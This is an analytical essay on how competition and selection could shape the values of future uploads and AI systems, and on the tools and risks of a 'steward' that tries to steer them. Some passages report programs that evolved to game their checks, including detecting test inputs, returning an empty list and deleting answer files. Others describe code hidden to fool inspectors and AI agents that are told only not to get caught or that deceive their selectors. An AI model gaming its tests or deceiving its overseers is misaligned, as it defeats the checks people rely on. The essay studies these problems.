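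Carlsmith adds that some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and that agents who reflect less may move faster even if they make mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on his talk gives the example of a race to launch the first space probes, which would put anyone who wanted to think before launching at a disadvantage.

Some of these disadvantages may not matter in practice, because a disadvantage is serious only if competition produces a rival that can exploit it. A paperclip maker that also refused to lie, for example, would gain nothing from a good agent's honesty. Taken literally, the assumption covers every possible rival, so Carlsmith can refute it by choosing whichever rival he likes, which he admits is a little like cheating. He also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

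### Locust-like values

An agent with locust-like values wants growth and consumption for their own sake, and is the hardest case for the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith imagines such an agent reaching a galaxy and burning all of it to travel one per cent faster to the next. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maker would want to do this, because each has a use for the galaxy. They could agree not to burn galaxies, but the locust-like agent would refuse because it wants to burn them.

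The patient civilisation could match its rival's speed only by destroying what it hoped to keep. A one per cent speed advantage would overcome a ten-light-year lead after a thousand light-years, but nobody knows whether burning a galaxy would add nearly that much speed. If the advantage is below one part in a billion, even locust-like agents gain almost nothing by burning galaxies.

Agents could also be locust-like to different degrees. Carlsmith thinks that valuing something useful, such as power, for its own sake may be a competitive advantage, so selection could gradually move a population towards locust-like values. In the discussion after his talk, he regretted the word "locust" because it suggests a pest, and wondered whether "power maximizer" would be fairer.

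Locust-like agents might attack their neighbours as well as outrun them. Carlsmith worries that if attackers had the advantage, peaceful powers would need enormous arsenals, and their rivals would gladly keep building more. A commenter on the transcript of Carlsmith's talk thought it perhaps 80 per cent likely that defenders would have the advantage in space, because attackers would have to send a great deal across long distances, while whoever reached resources first could protect them with a small fraction of those resources. The commenter concluded that doing nothing about locust-like agents might lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

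The 80 per cent is a rough guess. The commenter mentioned one strong counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they are too large to dodge.

The step from an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage to an expected loss of 20 per cent is also doubtful, because a defensive advantage protects whoever arrives first, including locust-like agents. If they claim half of the reachable galaxies first, half of the value is permanently lost even when defence has the advantage. If everything is lost in the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the expected loss is 60 per cent.

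Another comment raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would destroy everything it reached. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, somebody would have to police every part of the universe from which the collapse could spread, because defending one's own borders would not be enough.

### Extinction and a shrinking share

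Values can lose a competition without disappearing. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which a rival can "outcompete" the conscious, playful beings he calls "eudaemonic agents". In the first, the rival gradually takes over their resources until they die out. In the second, they survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

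He doubts that eudaemonic agents could keep their property forever against much more powerful neighbours, who might rob them or change the laws. But he doesn't treat their extinction as certain. If two plant species compete for the same space, the less efficient one will probably die out, but plants can't form alliances. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to a coalition. A conflict would probably involve shifting alliances that included both kinds of agent, and some eudaemonic agents might end up in the winning coalition with their safety guaranteed.

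Bostrom also counts the second outcome as a disaster, because of the resources lost to the rival. Strict property rights would protect only what eudaemonic agents already owned. These agents might win some new territory, but more efficient rivals would reach most of it first. Unclaimed oases pose the same problem in Hanson's model.

But a falling share need not mean a loss. Suppose eudaemonic agents own 100 of 200 units of resources, and later own 200 of 20,000. Their share has fallen from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but their holdings have doubled. If competitors created the new wealth, and the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have owned only 100 units, the eudaemonic agents have gained. If the other 19,800 units were already there for anyone to claim, they may have missed the chance to own far more. Bostrom allows that unconscious robots that owned property could be beneficial on balance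 if they increased total resources. His verdict of disaster is therefore strongest for land, matter and energy, because competitors can seize these but cannot create them.

### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from producing a world that almost nobody wants. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have unwanted effects. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central ruler. A strong defensive advantage could let communities ignore their competitors.

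His example of decentralised coordination is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places. They drew lots for the places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored one another, and no outside power had to enforce the rules.

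His example of defence is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where hunter-gatherers may have kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them by sea. Something similar may happen in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that none can affect another.

The three conditions don't work equally well against both kinds of competition. Coordination worked in Alanya because the fishers all wanted to prevent overfishing, but it would not have restrained someone who wanted the sea empty. A world government could restrain such a person by force. A defensive advantage works against either kind of rival, but it protects only what a community already holds.

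Most hunter-gatherers had none of the three conditions when farming spread. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to agree on limits across a continent.

The spread of farming probably involved both kinds of competition. Some bands may have taken up farming only because they would otherwise have lost their land to neighbours who farmed. If those neighbours were farming for the same reason, all of them might have welcomed a pact to go on foraging. But when a growing population of farmers drove foragers off good land, the farmers gained territory and had little reason to want such a pact.

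Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an unchosen, or "evolutionary", future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He offers no estimate of his own. Purely as an illustration, if the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the bound is

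0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi points out that even a government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life.

The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't first die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI systems. Assadi accounts for this risk by multiplying the bound by the probability that neither happens. If the chance of such a catastrophe were ten per cent, the bound would fall to 0.135.

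The bound assumes that competition is certain to determine the future if all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could prevent this, but someone who thought the best values were also highly competitive might reject the assumption. A future that nobody chose also need not be bad, so 15 per cent is not the probability of a disaster.

The formula is most useful for showing how much confidence is needed to dismiss the worry. Someone who thought each condition 80 per cent likely to hold, even if the earlier ones had failed, would get a bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Few people could justify that much confidence in all three. Near-certainty about any one of them would also be enough, but seems no easier to justify.

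### What each kind of competition asks of a steward

In negative-sum competition, a steward would be carrying out a wish that the competing powers share. It could ask each power whether it would accept a limit that also applied to its rivals. When both powers want resources to use later, both answer yes, and the steward only has to hold their deposits and check that they comply. It doesn't need to decide whose values are better, because each power gains by its own standards.

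When B wants growth for its own sake, A accepts the limit and B refuses. If the steward imposes it anyway, whether by a tax or by a ban, it is taking A's side. If it lets the race continue, B gets the outcome it prefers. The steward needs some reason to favour one of them, and the fact that it serves both doesn't supply one. (What could give it the authority to choose is a separate question.)

Many conflicts would involve both kinds of competition. A locust-like power and its neighbour might both want to avoid a war that would destroy the territory they were fighting over, so a steward could enforce a border that both preferred to fighting. But there would usually be many such borders, some better for one power and some better for the other, and the steward would have to pick one.

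The answer a steward got would also depend on when it asked. If it proposed a speed limit to a hundred colonies before any had launched a seed, nearly all might accept. If it waited until selection had shaped the frontier, it would be asking colonists whose ancestors had won the race by caring about little except speed. Most would refuse, and the steward could then slow the race only by overruling them.

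## How a steward could change what selection favours, and at what risk

Bostrom considers two methods a steward could use. It could prevent dangerous kinds of mind from arising, or it could change the fitness function so that conscious, playful minds multiply as fast as their rivals.

### Preventing dangerous types

Uploads could prevent almost all accidental changes. Software can compare each new copy with the original bit by bit and discard any that differ, so uploads need not accumulate copying errors as animals accumulate mutations. People also make mistakes when they alter themselves on purpose, and safety pacts would undo some of these by letting an unaltered copy reverse a change that turns out badly.

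Bostrom thinks prevention would fail on its own. A pact protects only people who want protection. Someone who wants to become a tireless worker with no other interests won't appoint an overseer to undo the change, and one such person may be enough if the type multiplies quickly. Selection can also act on existing types, since people already differ in how much they value leisure and how willing they are to be copied. The enthusiastic copier overtook 999 contented uploads without changing, and accurate copying would only help such a line of copies.

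A steward could insist on inspecting every change in advance, but the inspectors would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a billion uploads each change themselves once a year, one change in a thousand would create a dangerous mind, and inspectors miss one in a million of those. On average, one dangerous mind would get through each year.

### Why private wealth would not be enough

The main attraction of changing the fitness function is that an escaped type does much less harm if it has no advantage over anyone else. But a steward might not need to do this if people who value play could pay to keep playful minds running, much as patrons fund orchestras whose ticket sales don't cover their costs. Those people might own nearly everything at the start.

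Bostrom gives three reasons to think that a free market wouldn't protect eudaemonic agents for long. Two of them are that their property wouldn't be safe from stronger neighbours and that values drift. Suppose several founders each leave a fortune to support playful minds forever. Trustees who spend a little less on play and reinvest a little more will end up with most of the money, and eventually the typical trustee will hardly support play. Assadi suggests that AI systems could keep a founder's goals stable, because they can correct copying errors, need not age, and can return to an earlier state if their goals change. This would stop drift within a fund, but a fund that kept to its instructions would still fall behind one that didn't.

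Bostrom's remaining reason is free-riding, in which everyone leaves the cost to others, as with the conservation fund in the previous section. A tax avoids this because everyone has to contribute.

### A tax on lean workers

Suppose two kinds of upload each run on half of an economy's hardware. Lean workers only work, and each year they turn each unit of hardware into 1.25 units. Leisured workers turn each unit into 1.00, so they only replace what wears out. If nobody intervenes, lean workers will have about 90 per cent of the hardware after ten years.

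Now the steward takes a tenth of what lean workers produce and gives it to the leisured. For each unit of hardware, the lean workers keep

1.25 − 0.125 = 1.125,

and because the two groups are the same size, the leisured workers have

1.00 + 0.125 = 1.125.

Both groups now grow at the same rate, so their shares stay the same.

Protecting a smaller group costs less. If leisured workers run on a fraction q of the hardware, the tax rate that equalises growth is

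t = 0.2·q,

and both groups then yield 1.25 − 0.25q. Keeping a tenth of the hardware in leisured hands takes a tax of only 2 per cent.

The tax also corrects deviations in the leisured share. If that share fell to 40 per cent while the rate stayed at 10 per cent, the tax would be divided among fewer people. Each leisured unit would receive 0.1875, giving it 1.1875 against 1.125 for the lean, and the leisured share would recover. The steward's choice of rate therefore determines the leisured share.

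This works only while the yields stay the same. If engineers raised the lean group's yield to 1.50, the steward would need a rate of about 17 per cent to keep half the hardware with the leisured group. It would therefore have to keep measuring both groups' yields for as long as the policy lasted.

### Other instruments

A steward could also ban a type, ration copying, require each new copy to start with savings, or set hardware aside.

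| Instrument | Effect on multiplication | What the steward must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a type | Stops the type from multiplying | Which minds belong to it | A member that escapes notice keeps its whole advantage |
| Tax and subsidy | Narrows or closes the gap between types | What each mind produces and how it lives | Lean workers gain by passing as leisured |
| Licence to copy | Limits the number of copies | How many copies each mind has | The richest families may buy up the licences |
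| Required endowment | Makes each copy cost more | What each copy owns at the start | Selection slows down but keeps its direction |
| Protected reserve | Shelters some minds from competition | Who uses the reserved hardware | Its share shrinks as the outside economy grows |

The effect of an endowment follows from the earlier growth formula. If each copy must start with savings of E, a family grows at a rate of

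g = (w − m) / (K + E).

Suppose making a copy costs 1,000 and the law requires each copy to hold 4,000 in savings that it may not spend on further copies. Ignoring interest, every family then grows at a fifth of its former rate, so the difference in growth rates between any two families also shrinks to a fifth. A takeover that would have taken nine years takes 45, but the most productive family still wins eventually. The savings also make the copies safer from destitution.

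The effect of a licence depends on whether its owner can sell it. If owners can sell, productive families will outbid the others, and the population will change in the same direction as before, but within a fixed total. If each upload may make one replacement for itself and can't sell that right, only families that don't use it will shrink. But employers could still choose whom to hire under a limit on numbers, so a steward that wanted to protect leisure would need another measure as well.

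Reserving hardware for playful minds is the simplest way to guarantee that some of them survive, because it doesn't require the steward to measure anyone else's output. However, a fixed reserve becomes a negligible share of a growing economy, and its residents would be too weak to defend it themselves.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could do it

Suppose a neighbouring society consists only of lean workers and doesn't tax them. Its hardware grows by 25 per cent a year, while the hardware of the society that uses half for leisure grows by 12.5 per cent. If both start with the same amount, the neighbour has ten times as much after 22 years and a hundred times as much after 44. This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could control the fitness function for long.

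His argument is weaker when the programme is small. A society that reserves only a tenth of its hardware for leisure grows by 22.5 per cent a year, and its untaxed neighbour needs about 114 years to become ten times as large as it. Falling behind also matters less if the neighbour can't attack and has no unclaimed territory to take.

Several societies could agree to levy the same tax. This would be consistent with Bostrom's view, since he counts a stable alliance as a singleton, but it wouldn't require a world government. Assadi cites the successful campaign to limit CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, as a case of states cooperating without a central power. Members could also withhold something valuable from cheats. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power but withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build weapons.

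Each member would need to check that the others were collecting the tax, and software can deceive even expert inspectors. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers had to hide malicious behaviour in code that looked harmless. The code was supposed to confirm that an object was a nuclear weapon, so that a country could get credit for dismantling it. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, and would have accepted an object containing very little fissile material. Future minds may have better ways to prove their honesty, but Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour transparency over deception.

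No state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi thinks one could if its economy suddenly outgrew all the others. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. But a country that gained power this way would probably have few leisured workers and little wish to tax the rest for their benefit. A singleton formed by agreement before the race seems more likely to want the policy.

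Even a singleton might eventually meet an alien civilisation that had never restrained its own competition. Carlsmith accepts that a restrained civilisation would probably lose to such a rival or get drawn into an arms race, though he suspects life is so rare that there may be nobody within reach.

### How selection works against the rules

Any rule that slows a type's growth gives an advantage to members that evade it. In the tax example, a lean worker who passes as leisured keeps its full 1.25 and collects the subsidy of 0.125, for a total of 1.375, while honest workers of both kinds have 1.125. If such impostors start with one unit of hardware in a million, they will have one in a hundred after about 46 years.

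The steward can stop them without catching them all. If it confiscates the hardware of every impostor it detects, and the chance of detection in a year is d, impostors multiply by

1.375·(1 − d),

so their share falls if d is above about 18 per cent. But this must be true of every kind of impostor. If inspectors catch half of most kinds each year but only a tenth of one kind, that kind will spread, and the overall detection rate will fall even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

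Researchers have seen something similar in computer experiments. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs by copying, varying and selecting them. In one, a researcher named Ofria wanted to prevent a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

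Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched those of the normal environment. This helped, but the programs then evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that did them half the time had an even chance of passing. He succeeded by tracking each lineage in the normal environment and deleting any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

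The final method worked because it measured copying directly, where it happened. This suggests that a steward could enforce a limit on copies more easily than a rule about character or motives. But Ofria could observe every program and delete any of them immediately, and a steward with the same power over people could do almost anything to them.

Leisure would be especially hard to subsidise because it has no simple measure. In another anecdote, researchers used software that evolves repairs for faulty programs to fix one that sorted numbers. They scored each repair by whether the output was in order. The software produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as being in order. A subsidy for hours spent at play might similarly produce millions of minds that work while running a game in the background that needs little computing power.

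In a third case, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to every candidate. A steward would also have to protect its measurements against minds that would benefit from corrupting them.

### What birth limits achieved and cost

The most familiar precedents for legal limits on reproduction are human birth policies. China introduced its one-child policy in 1979 and 1980, and officials enforced it with quotas, fines and, at times, compulsory abortion and sterilisation. In 1983, doctors performed about 20 million sterilisations.

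The Chinese government has claimed that its birth policies prevented 400 million births. Many demographers think the one-child rule itself prevented far fewer. The average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade, during an earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families. Fertility also fell steeply in countries such as Thailand, which had no one-child rule.

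Some of the harm came from how parents responded. Many who could have only one or two children wanted a son, and by the mid-2000s there were about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, when the normal ratio is about 105. Similar imbalances appeared in some countries without such a policy, so the policy was not the only cause. Other parents hid births from officials, which left their children without the registration they needed for school and health care.

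The policy also worked as a fitness function, because it allowed most ethnic minorities more children than the Han majority. The minorities' share of the population rose from about 6.7 per cent in 1982 to 8.9 per cent in 2020. Part of this increase came from people changing their registered ethnicity, and a lean worker might similarly claim to be leisured.

India's government coerced people more suddenly during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when officials sterilised more than six million men in a single year. Voters removed the government in 1977, partly out of anger over the sterilisations.

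Romania's government tried to raise births instead. It banned most abortions in 1966, and fertility nearly doubled the next year. But couples found ways around the law, and by the early 1980s fertility had fallen most of the way back. Thousands of women died from illegal abortions.

These cases show that governments can influence birth rates, at least for a time, but that harsh enforcement is cruel and people adapt to it quickly. They are weaker evidence about whether selection would defeat a limit on uploads, because each policy lasted at most two human generations. Copying an upload would also be easier to hide than a pregnancy, since someone could do it in a locked room. But running many copies takes chips and electricity, which a steward could monitor without watching anyone's private life.

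### Blind and planned selection

People have also used selection successfully for their own purposes. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and breeders have made many livestock animals tamer and more useful. Whether a steward could do something similar depends partly on how much planning changes selection, which philosophers have debated in the case of AI systems.

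Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems even if some developers built altruistic ones. In his hypothetical example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs only not to get caught. The agents with the weaker rule have more options, so they tend to do better, and other companies copy them. Since many generations of AI systems could pass within minutes, he expected selection to change them much faster than it changes animals. He proposed countering this selection by designing the systems' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

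Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development could meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks bases his prediction of selfish AI on blind selection in nature, whereas people with foresight choose which AI systems to build and copy. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, but breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones breed. Breeders can also produce fighting dogs if they want them, so what selection produces depends on who controls reproduction and what they want.

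On this account, animals are domesticated while people control their breeding and "go feral" when they escape that control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

They also doubt that market competition is blind selection. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers want safety, regulators insist on it, and accidents are expensive. Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements over security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power also became safer as the industry developed.

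These examples support changing the fitness function more than leaving markets alone. Regulation and liability laws helped make safe airlines profitable, and passengers could see when a plane had crashed. But a customer who hires an upload to check invoices may not know or care whether it has free time or feels anything. Employers can plan carefully and still select for lean workers if that is what their customers pay for.

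AI systems might deceive the people who select them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this can't explain how selfishness first evolved, because an intention to deceive already presupposes selfishness. They add that each generation would have to become a little more selfish without provoking developers into selecting against it. The first reply seems incomplete, because Ofria's programs evolved to pass his test without having any intentions. But Ofria noticed the problem and eventually solved it, which supports the second reply in cases where someone is watching closely.

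Uploads who can copy themselves freely would be feral in this sense from the start. A steward that required its approval for every copy would domesticate them completely. A tax is less intrusive, because uploads still decide whether to copy themselves and the steward changes only how much copying they can afford. Either way, the steward would be breeding people as breeders breed animals, and the results would depend on what it selected for.

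### Tyranny, decay and the fear of successors

A steward strong enough to steer selection would also be strong enough to oppress everyone. Assadi quotes a 2008 essay by Caplan about what might happen if a totalitarian state ruled the whole world. The state's leaders would have no foreign society from which to learn that people could live better. They could no longer borrow ideas from freer countries, but they wouldn't need to, since no rival could overtake them. Stagnation might even make the regime safer, because rulers would find it easier to "avoid all change" than to work out which changes threaten them.

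Many dictatorships have loosened when the dictator died. Assadi points out that people who didn't age could remain in power indefinitely, and an AI steward need not age either. He says this could help humanity choose its future, but it would help a tyrant just as much. India's voters could reverse a cruel policy within two years, but the subjects of a permanent world government might never get the chance.

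A government without rivals could also decay. According to Assadi, Hanson worries that a world government would "rot", as organisms, machines, software, legal systems and companies tend to do. Customers can leave a slow and wasteful company for a competitor, but nobody could leave a world government.

A steward could reduce this danger by using competition. Assadi notes that a society which has chosen its future may still have businesses competing for customers and politicians competing for votes, because someone set up those contests for a purpose. A steward might also let regions use different tax rates, with fixed borders so that the fastest-growing region can't absorb the others. This would restore some of the outside comparison that Caplan fears losing, though it wouldn't give the steward a rival.

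Carlsmith raises a different fear by comparing some efforts to prevent dangerous competitors to Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A steward that destroyed every kind of mind that might grow strong would be punishing successors for things they had not done. It might also misjudge them. A Stone Age steward that forbade farming might have spared people much hardship, but it would also have prevented cities and writing.

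Assadi suggests measuring what an effort to stop value erosion could achieve as

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given the effort).

He suspects that the difference is small, because if competition is powerful enough to determine the future, efforts to resist it will probably have little effect. Even a meaningful reduction in the chance of value erosion might not justify the risks it brings. For illustration, suppose a steward lowers the chance of value erosion from 15 per cent to 10 per cent but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If it has no other effects, the steward does more good than harm only when permanent tyranny is less than five-thirds as bad as value erosion.

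### A minimal rule or full steering

A steward could try to limit its own power by enforcing only one rule, that nobody may create agents with locust-like values, and letting everyone else compete freely. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require at least this much restraint on competition, despite the risks.

The rule would not protect leisure, because a lean worker who saves for its descendants isn't locust-like. Without a tax, its hardware still grows to 1.25 units while a leisured worker's stays at 1.00. Values also come in degrees, so if the steward forbade minds that cared about growth more than a set amount, selection would favour those just below the limit, and the population would gather there.

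Enforcing the rule may also take more power than its brevity suggests. The rule depends on preventing a dangerous type from arising, so, like Bostrom's first option, it could fail after a single escape. In a civilisation spread over many star systems, the steward would have to inspect new minds in all of them. Its subjects would probably have no privacy, though they would otherwise be free to live as they liked.

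Full steering could protect leisure and play as well, and it could tolerate occasional escapes as long as inspectors caught each kind of impostor often enough. But the steward would have to decide which ways of life deserved support, measure them, and adjust its taxes whenever technology changed. It could make mistakes at each step, and people would have many opportunities to use its power for themselves. Governments already tax and regulate competition without controlling everything, so a steward could also stop well short of full steering.

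One compromise would combine the ban on locust-like agents with the 2 per cent tax that keeps a tenth of the hardware for leisured lives. The steward would still have to decide who qualified for the subsidy, but misjudging what makes a life good would directly distort only a tenth of the economy. The rest would remain open to competition. Anyone who fears the steward more than the competitors could reasonably accept that, although it would be a serious loss to those who think lean lives contain almost nothing of value.

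## What descendants' wishes count for when selection has shaped them

Nearly every measure in the previous section requires the steward to decide which ways of life to support. It could leave that decision to the people it serves, and a short argument suggests that it should:

1. A steward should do what humanity's descendants want.
2. Descendants whom selection has shaped will want what selection favours.
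3. So a steward should not resist selection.

The argument is appealing because a steward that overrules people on the grounds that their values are wrong looks a lot like a tyrant. But the phrase "what humanity's descendants want" doesn't specify how to count them, and when minds can copy themselves, the result can depend almost entirely on the counting method.

Selected minds may also not want what selection favours. Evolution favoured large families, but people invented contraception to have fewer children. Hard-working uploads might similarly hate the competition that produced them and vote to end it. Hanson expects continued competition to eventually bring what minds want into line with what selection favours, so the premise would become truer the longer selection lasted.

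### Counting copies

Suppose 999 of a thousand founders want a legal limit on copying and one opposes it. Before anyone passes a law, the opponent makes a million copies of itself. There are now 1,001,000 minds, and 1,000,001 of them oppose the limit. Opposition has risen from 0.1 per cent to 99.9 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

A steward could also give each founder one vote to divide among their copies, or give votes in proportion to wealth. For voting by wealth, suppose each of the 999 owns 1,000 machines and each member of the copying line owns only the machine it runs on.

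| Method | Share of votes against the limit | How opponents could gain votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 99.9 per cent | Make more copies |
| One vote per founder, divided among copies | 0.1 per cent | Persuade members of other lines |
| Votes in proportion to machines owned | About 50 per cent | Acquire more machines |

If every copy of a mind gets a vote, whoever can pay for the most copies can win every election. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. A reader commenting on *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* objects that giving every copy a vote would require the law to restrict copying severely, even though anyone rich enough to run copies would find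 them very desirable.

Dividing a founder's vote among copies may be fair if we would accept the same rule for human beings, even though it may look like discrimination against uploads. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest this comparison in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They expect that societies would limit births, perhaps with quotas or by making parents post a bond, if people could get a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making creators share their votes with their copies.

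Under this rule, votes shift only when someone changes their mind, so copying alone can never change a result. The rule might also be easy to run, because large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature, as Hanson pointed out in 1994.

The rule becomes less fair as copies grow apart. A copy that has lived independently for sixty years may have little in common with its founder, but it still has only a millionth of a vote on the laws it lives under. The steward could give each copy a full vote after, say, twenty years, but then a founder could make a million copies today and control an election in twenty years.

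Votes in proportion to wealth at least reflect what each side could defend in a conflict. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that a theory which weights people's preferences by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". Wealth-weighted voting would also allow selection to shape the outcome again, because the lineages that reinvest most would eventually own most of the machines and so hold most of the votes.

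None of this makes a copy's suffering matter less. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. They also argue that digital minds could have very strong claims to resources. For example, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, they see a powerful reason to give it to the digital minds in a shortage. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that part of this argument confuses the strength of a group's claim with the strength of each member's, since being numerous doesn't make any individual better at turning resources into well-being.

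People disagree about whether to add up copies' claims. But even a steward that adds them up can separate a copy's claim to decent treatment from its claim to decide who exists next. It can count each of a million copies fully when relieving their suffering, and still refuse to let them decide by weight of numbers how many more copies are made.

### Persuasion and replacement

Support for the limit can fall because supporters change their minds or because opponents leave more descendants. A steward that knows which founder each mind came from can measure the two effects separately. It calculates what support would be if every mind still held its founder's original opinion. The drop from the original level of support to that figure comes from differences in the number of descendants, and the rest comes from changes of mind.

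Suppose the copier makes only 999 copies, while 400 of the other founders hear arguments against the limit and accept them. Support falls from 99.9 per cent (999 of 1,000) to 30 per cent (599 of 1,999). If nobody had changed their mind, it would have fallen to 50 per cent. Replacement therefore accounts for about 50 percentage points of the fall and changes of mind for about 20.

The 400 founders had wanted the limit but gave it up because the reasons against it convinced them, which is some evidence that the limit is a bad idea. The 999 copies add no evidence, because they only repeat what one founder already thought. Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

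Replacement can provide evidence about practical matters. If uploads that use a new cooling system multiply faster, the system probably works. Goals are different because, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in a passage Carlsmith quotes, false beliefs lead to failed predictions, but there is no similar check on wanting the wrong thing. Some goals do lose out in competition, but this shows only that they slow multiplication.

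A mind can also change without weighing any reasons. Bostrom and Shulman worry that employers, governments or criminals may pressure digital minds to alter their own motives. Someone might also choose an alteration without seeing its drawbacks, then be unwilling to reverse it because their new motives favor keeping it. Carlsmith thinks it matters how the influence works, as well as whether the person consents, understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. He is happy for people to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons directly.

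According to Carlsmith, it is harder to say how persuasion differs from conditioning if there are no moral facts independent of what people want, because moral arguments then can't bring people closer to such facts. The clearest case of persuasion is helping someone see what follows from values they already have. The 400 founders could have been persuaded in this way if, for example, they had wanted the limit to protect poor uploads and then learned that it would hurt those uploads.

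### Hanson's parity argument

Hanson's strongest reply is that our own values also came from selection. Most of us are glad that no ancient steward stopped the process before it reached us, so we seem to have no right to stop it before it reaches our descendants. He accepts that competition will keep changing them, including their values. He cares about the results, but he thinks modest change is acceptable. For example, people might get so used to communicating by text that they lose interest in sound, and music might become a minority taste. He doesn't think this would be terrible enough to justify great risks to prevent it, and he is more afraid of a single permanent ruler.

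According to Carlsmith, Hanson denies that values have changed mainly because people reasoned their way to better ones, and he expects people ten generations from now to have very different values from ours, even without AI. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a debate in which Hanson suggests that most fear of AI may really be fear of future change in general.

Carlsmith replies that our gladness is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If some horrible mistake filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that nobody had prevented it. He proposes asking instead whether the ancient Greeks, on full reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more like them. They might be glad in the case of slavery. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, but if good arguments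 would have changed his mind, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

This defence is not open to Hanson if he thinks that reason had little to do with the change. Suppose the Greeks would still have been horrified by us after hearing every argument. By analogy, we should expect to be horrified by our descendants even after careful thought, which is no reason to welcome them. (Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be.)

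The parity between past human selection and selection among uploads is also incomplete. Selection gave people the ability to argue, and some of the changes we are proudest of involved a lot of argument, but one upload's copies could take over a population without any. Earlier people also couldn't stop selection. If a steward could, letting it continue would be a choice that needed reasons.

Even if our values and a lean worker's have equally accidental origins, that proves less than Hanson needs, because neither set gets special authority from its origins. Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Such an argument might make a steward less confident about our values, but it wouldn't give the steward a reason to prefer the products of further selection.

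Hanson's argument works better against a steward that wants to preserve today's values in detail. He asks how broadly to define the values that must never change. Nobody insists that our descendants like our clothes, but if we require only that they value something, even locust-like agents qualify. A defender of limits has to choose values in between, such as caring about others or enjoying some things for their own sake, and explain why they matter more than a taste for music.

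A steward needs a better reason to resist selection than the fact that descendants' values will differ from ours. Carlsmith doesn't treat every difference in values as a disaster. He points out that someone who did couldn't trust other living people with the future, or even themselves, since reading a book or falling in love might change them for good. He suggests that much of the problem is about the balance of power, because people with different values already live together, partly because none of them can impose their values on everyone else. A commenter on his essay adds that if every difference in values were a disaster, ordinary population growth would be a threat too, since it adds people who don't share our exact values. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off if Earth had 800 million people instead of eight billion.

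### Contentment that selection produces

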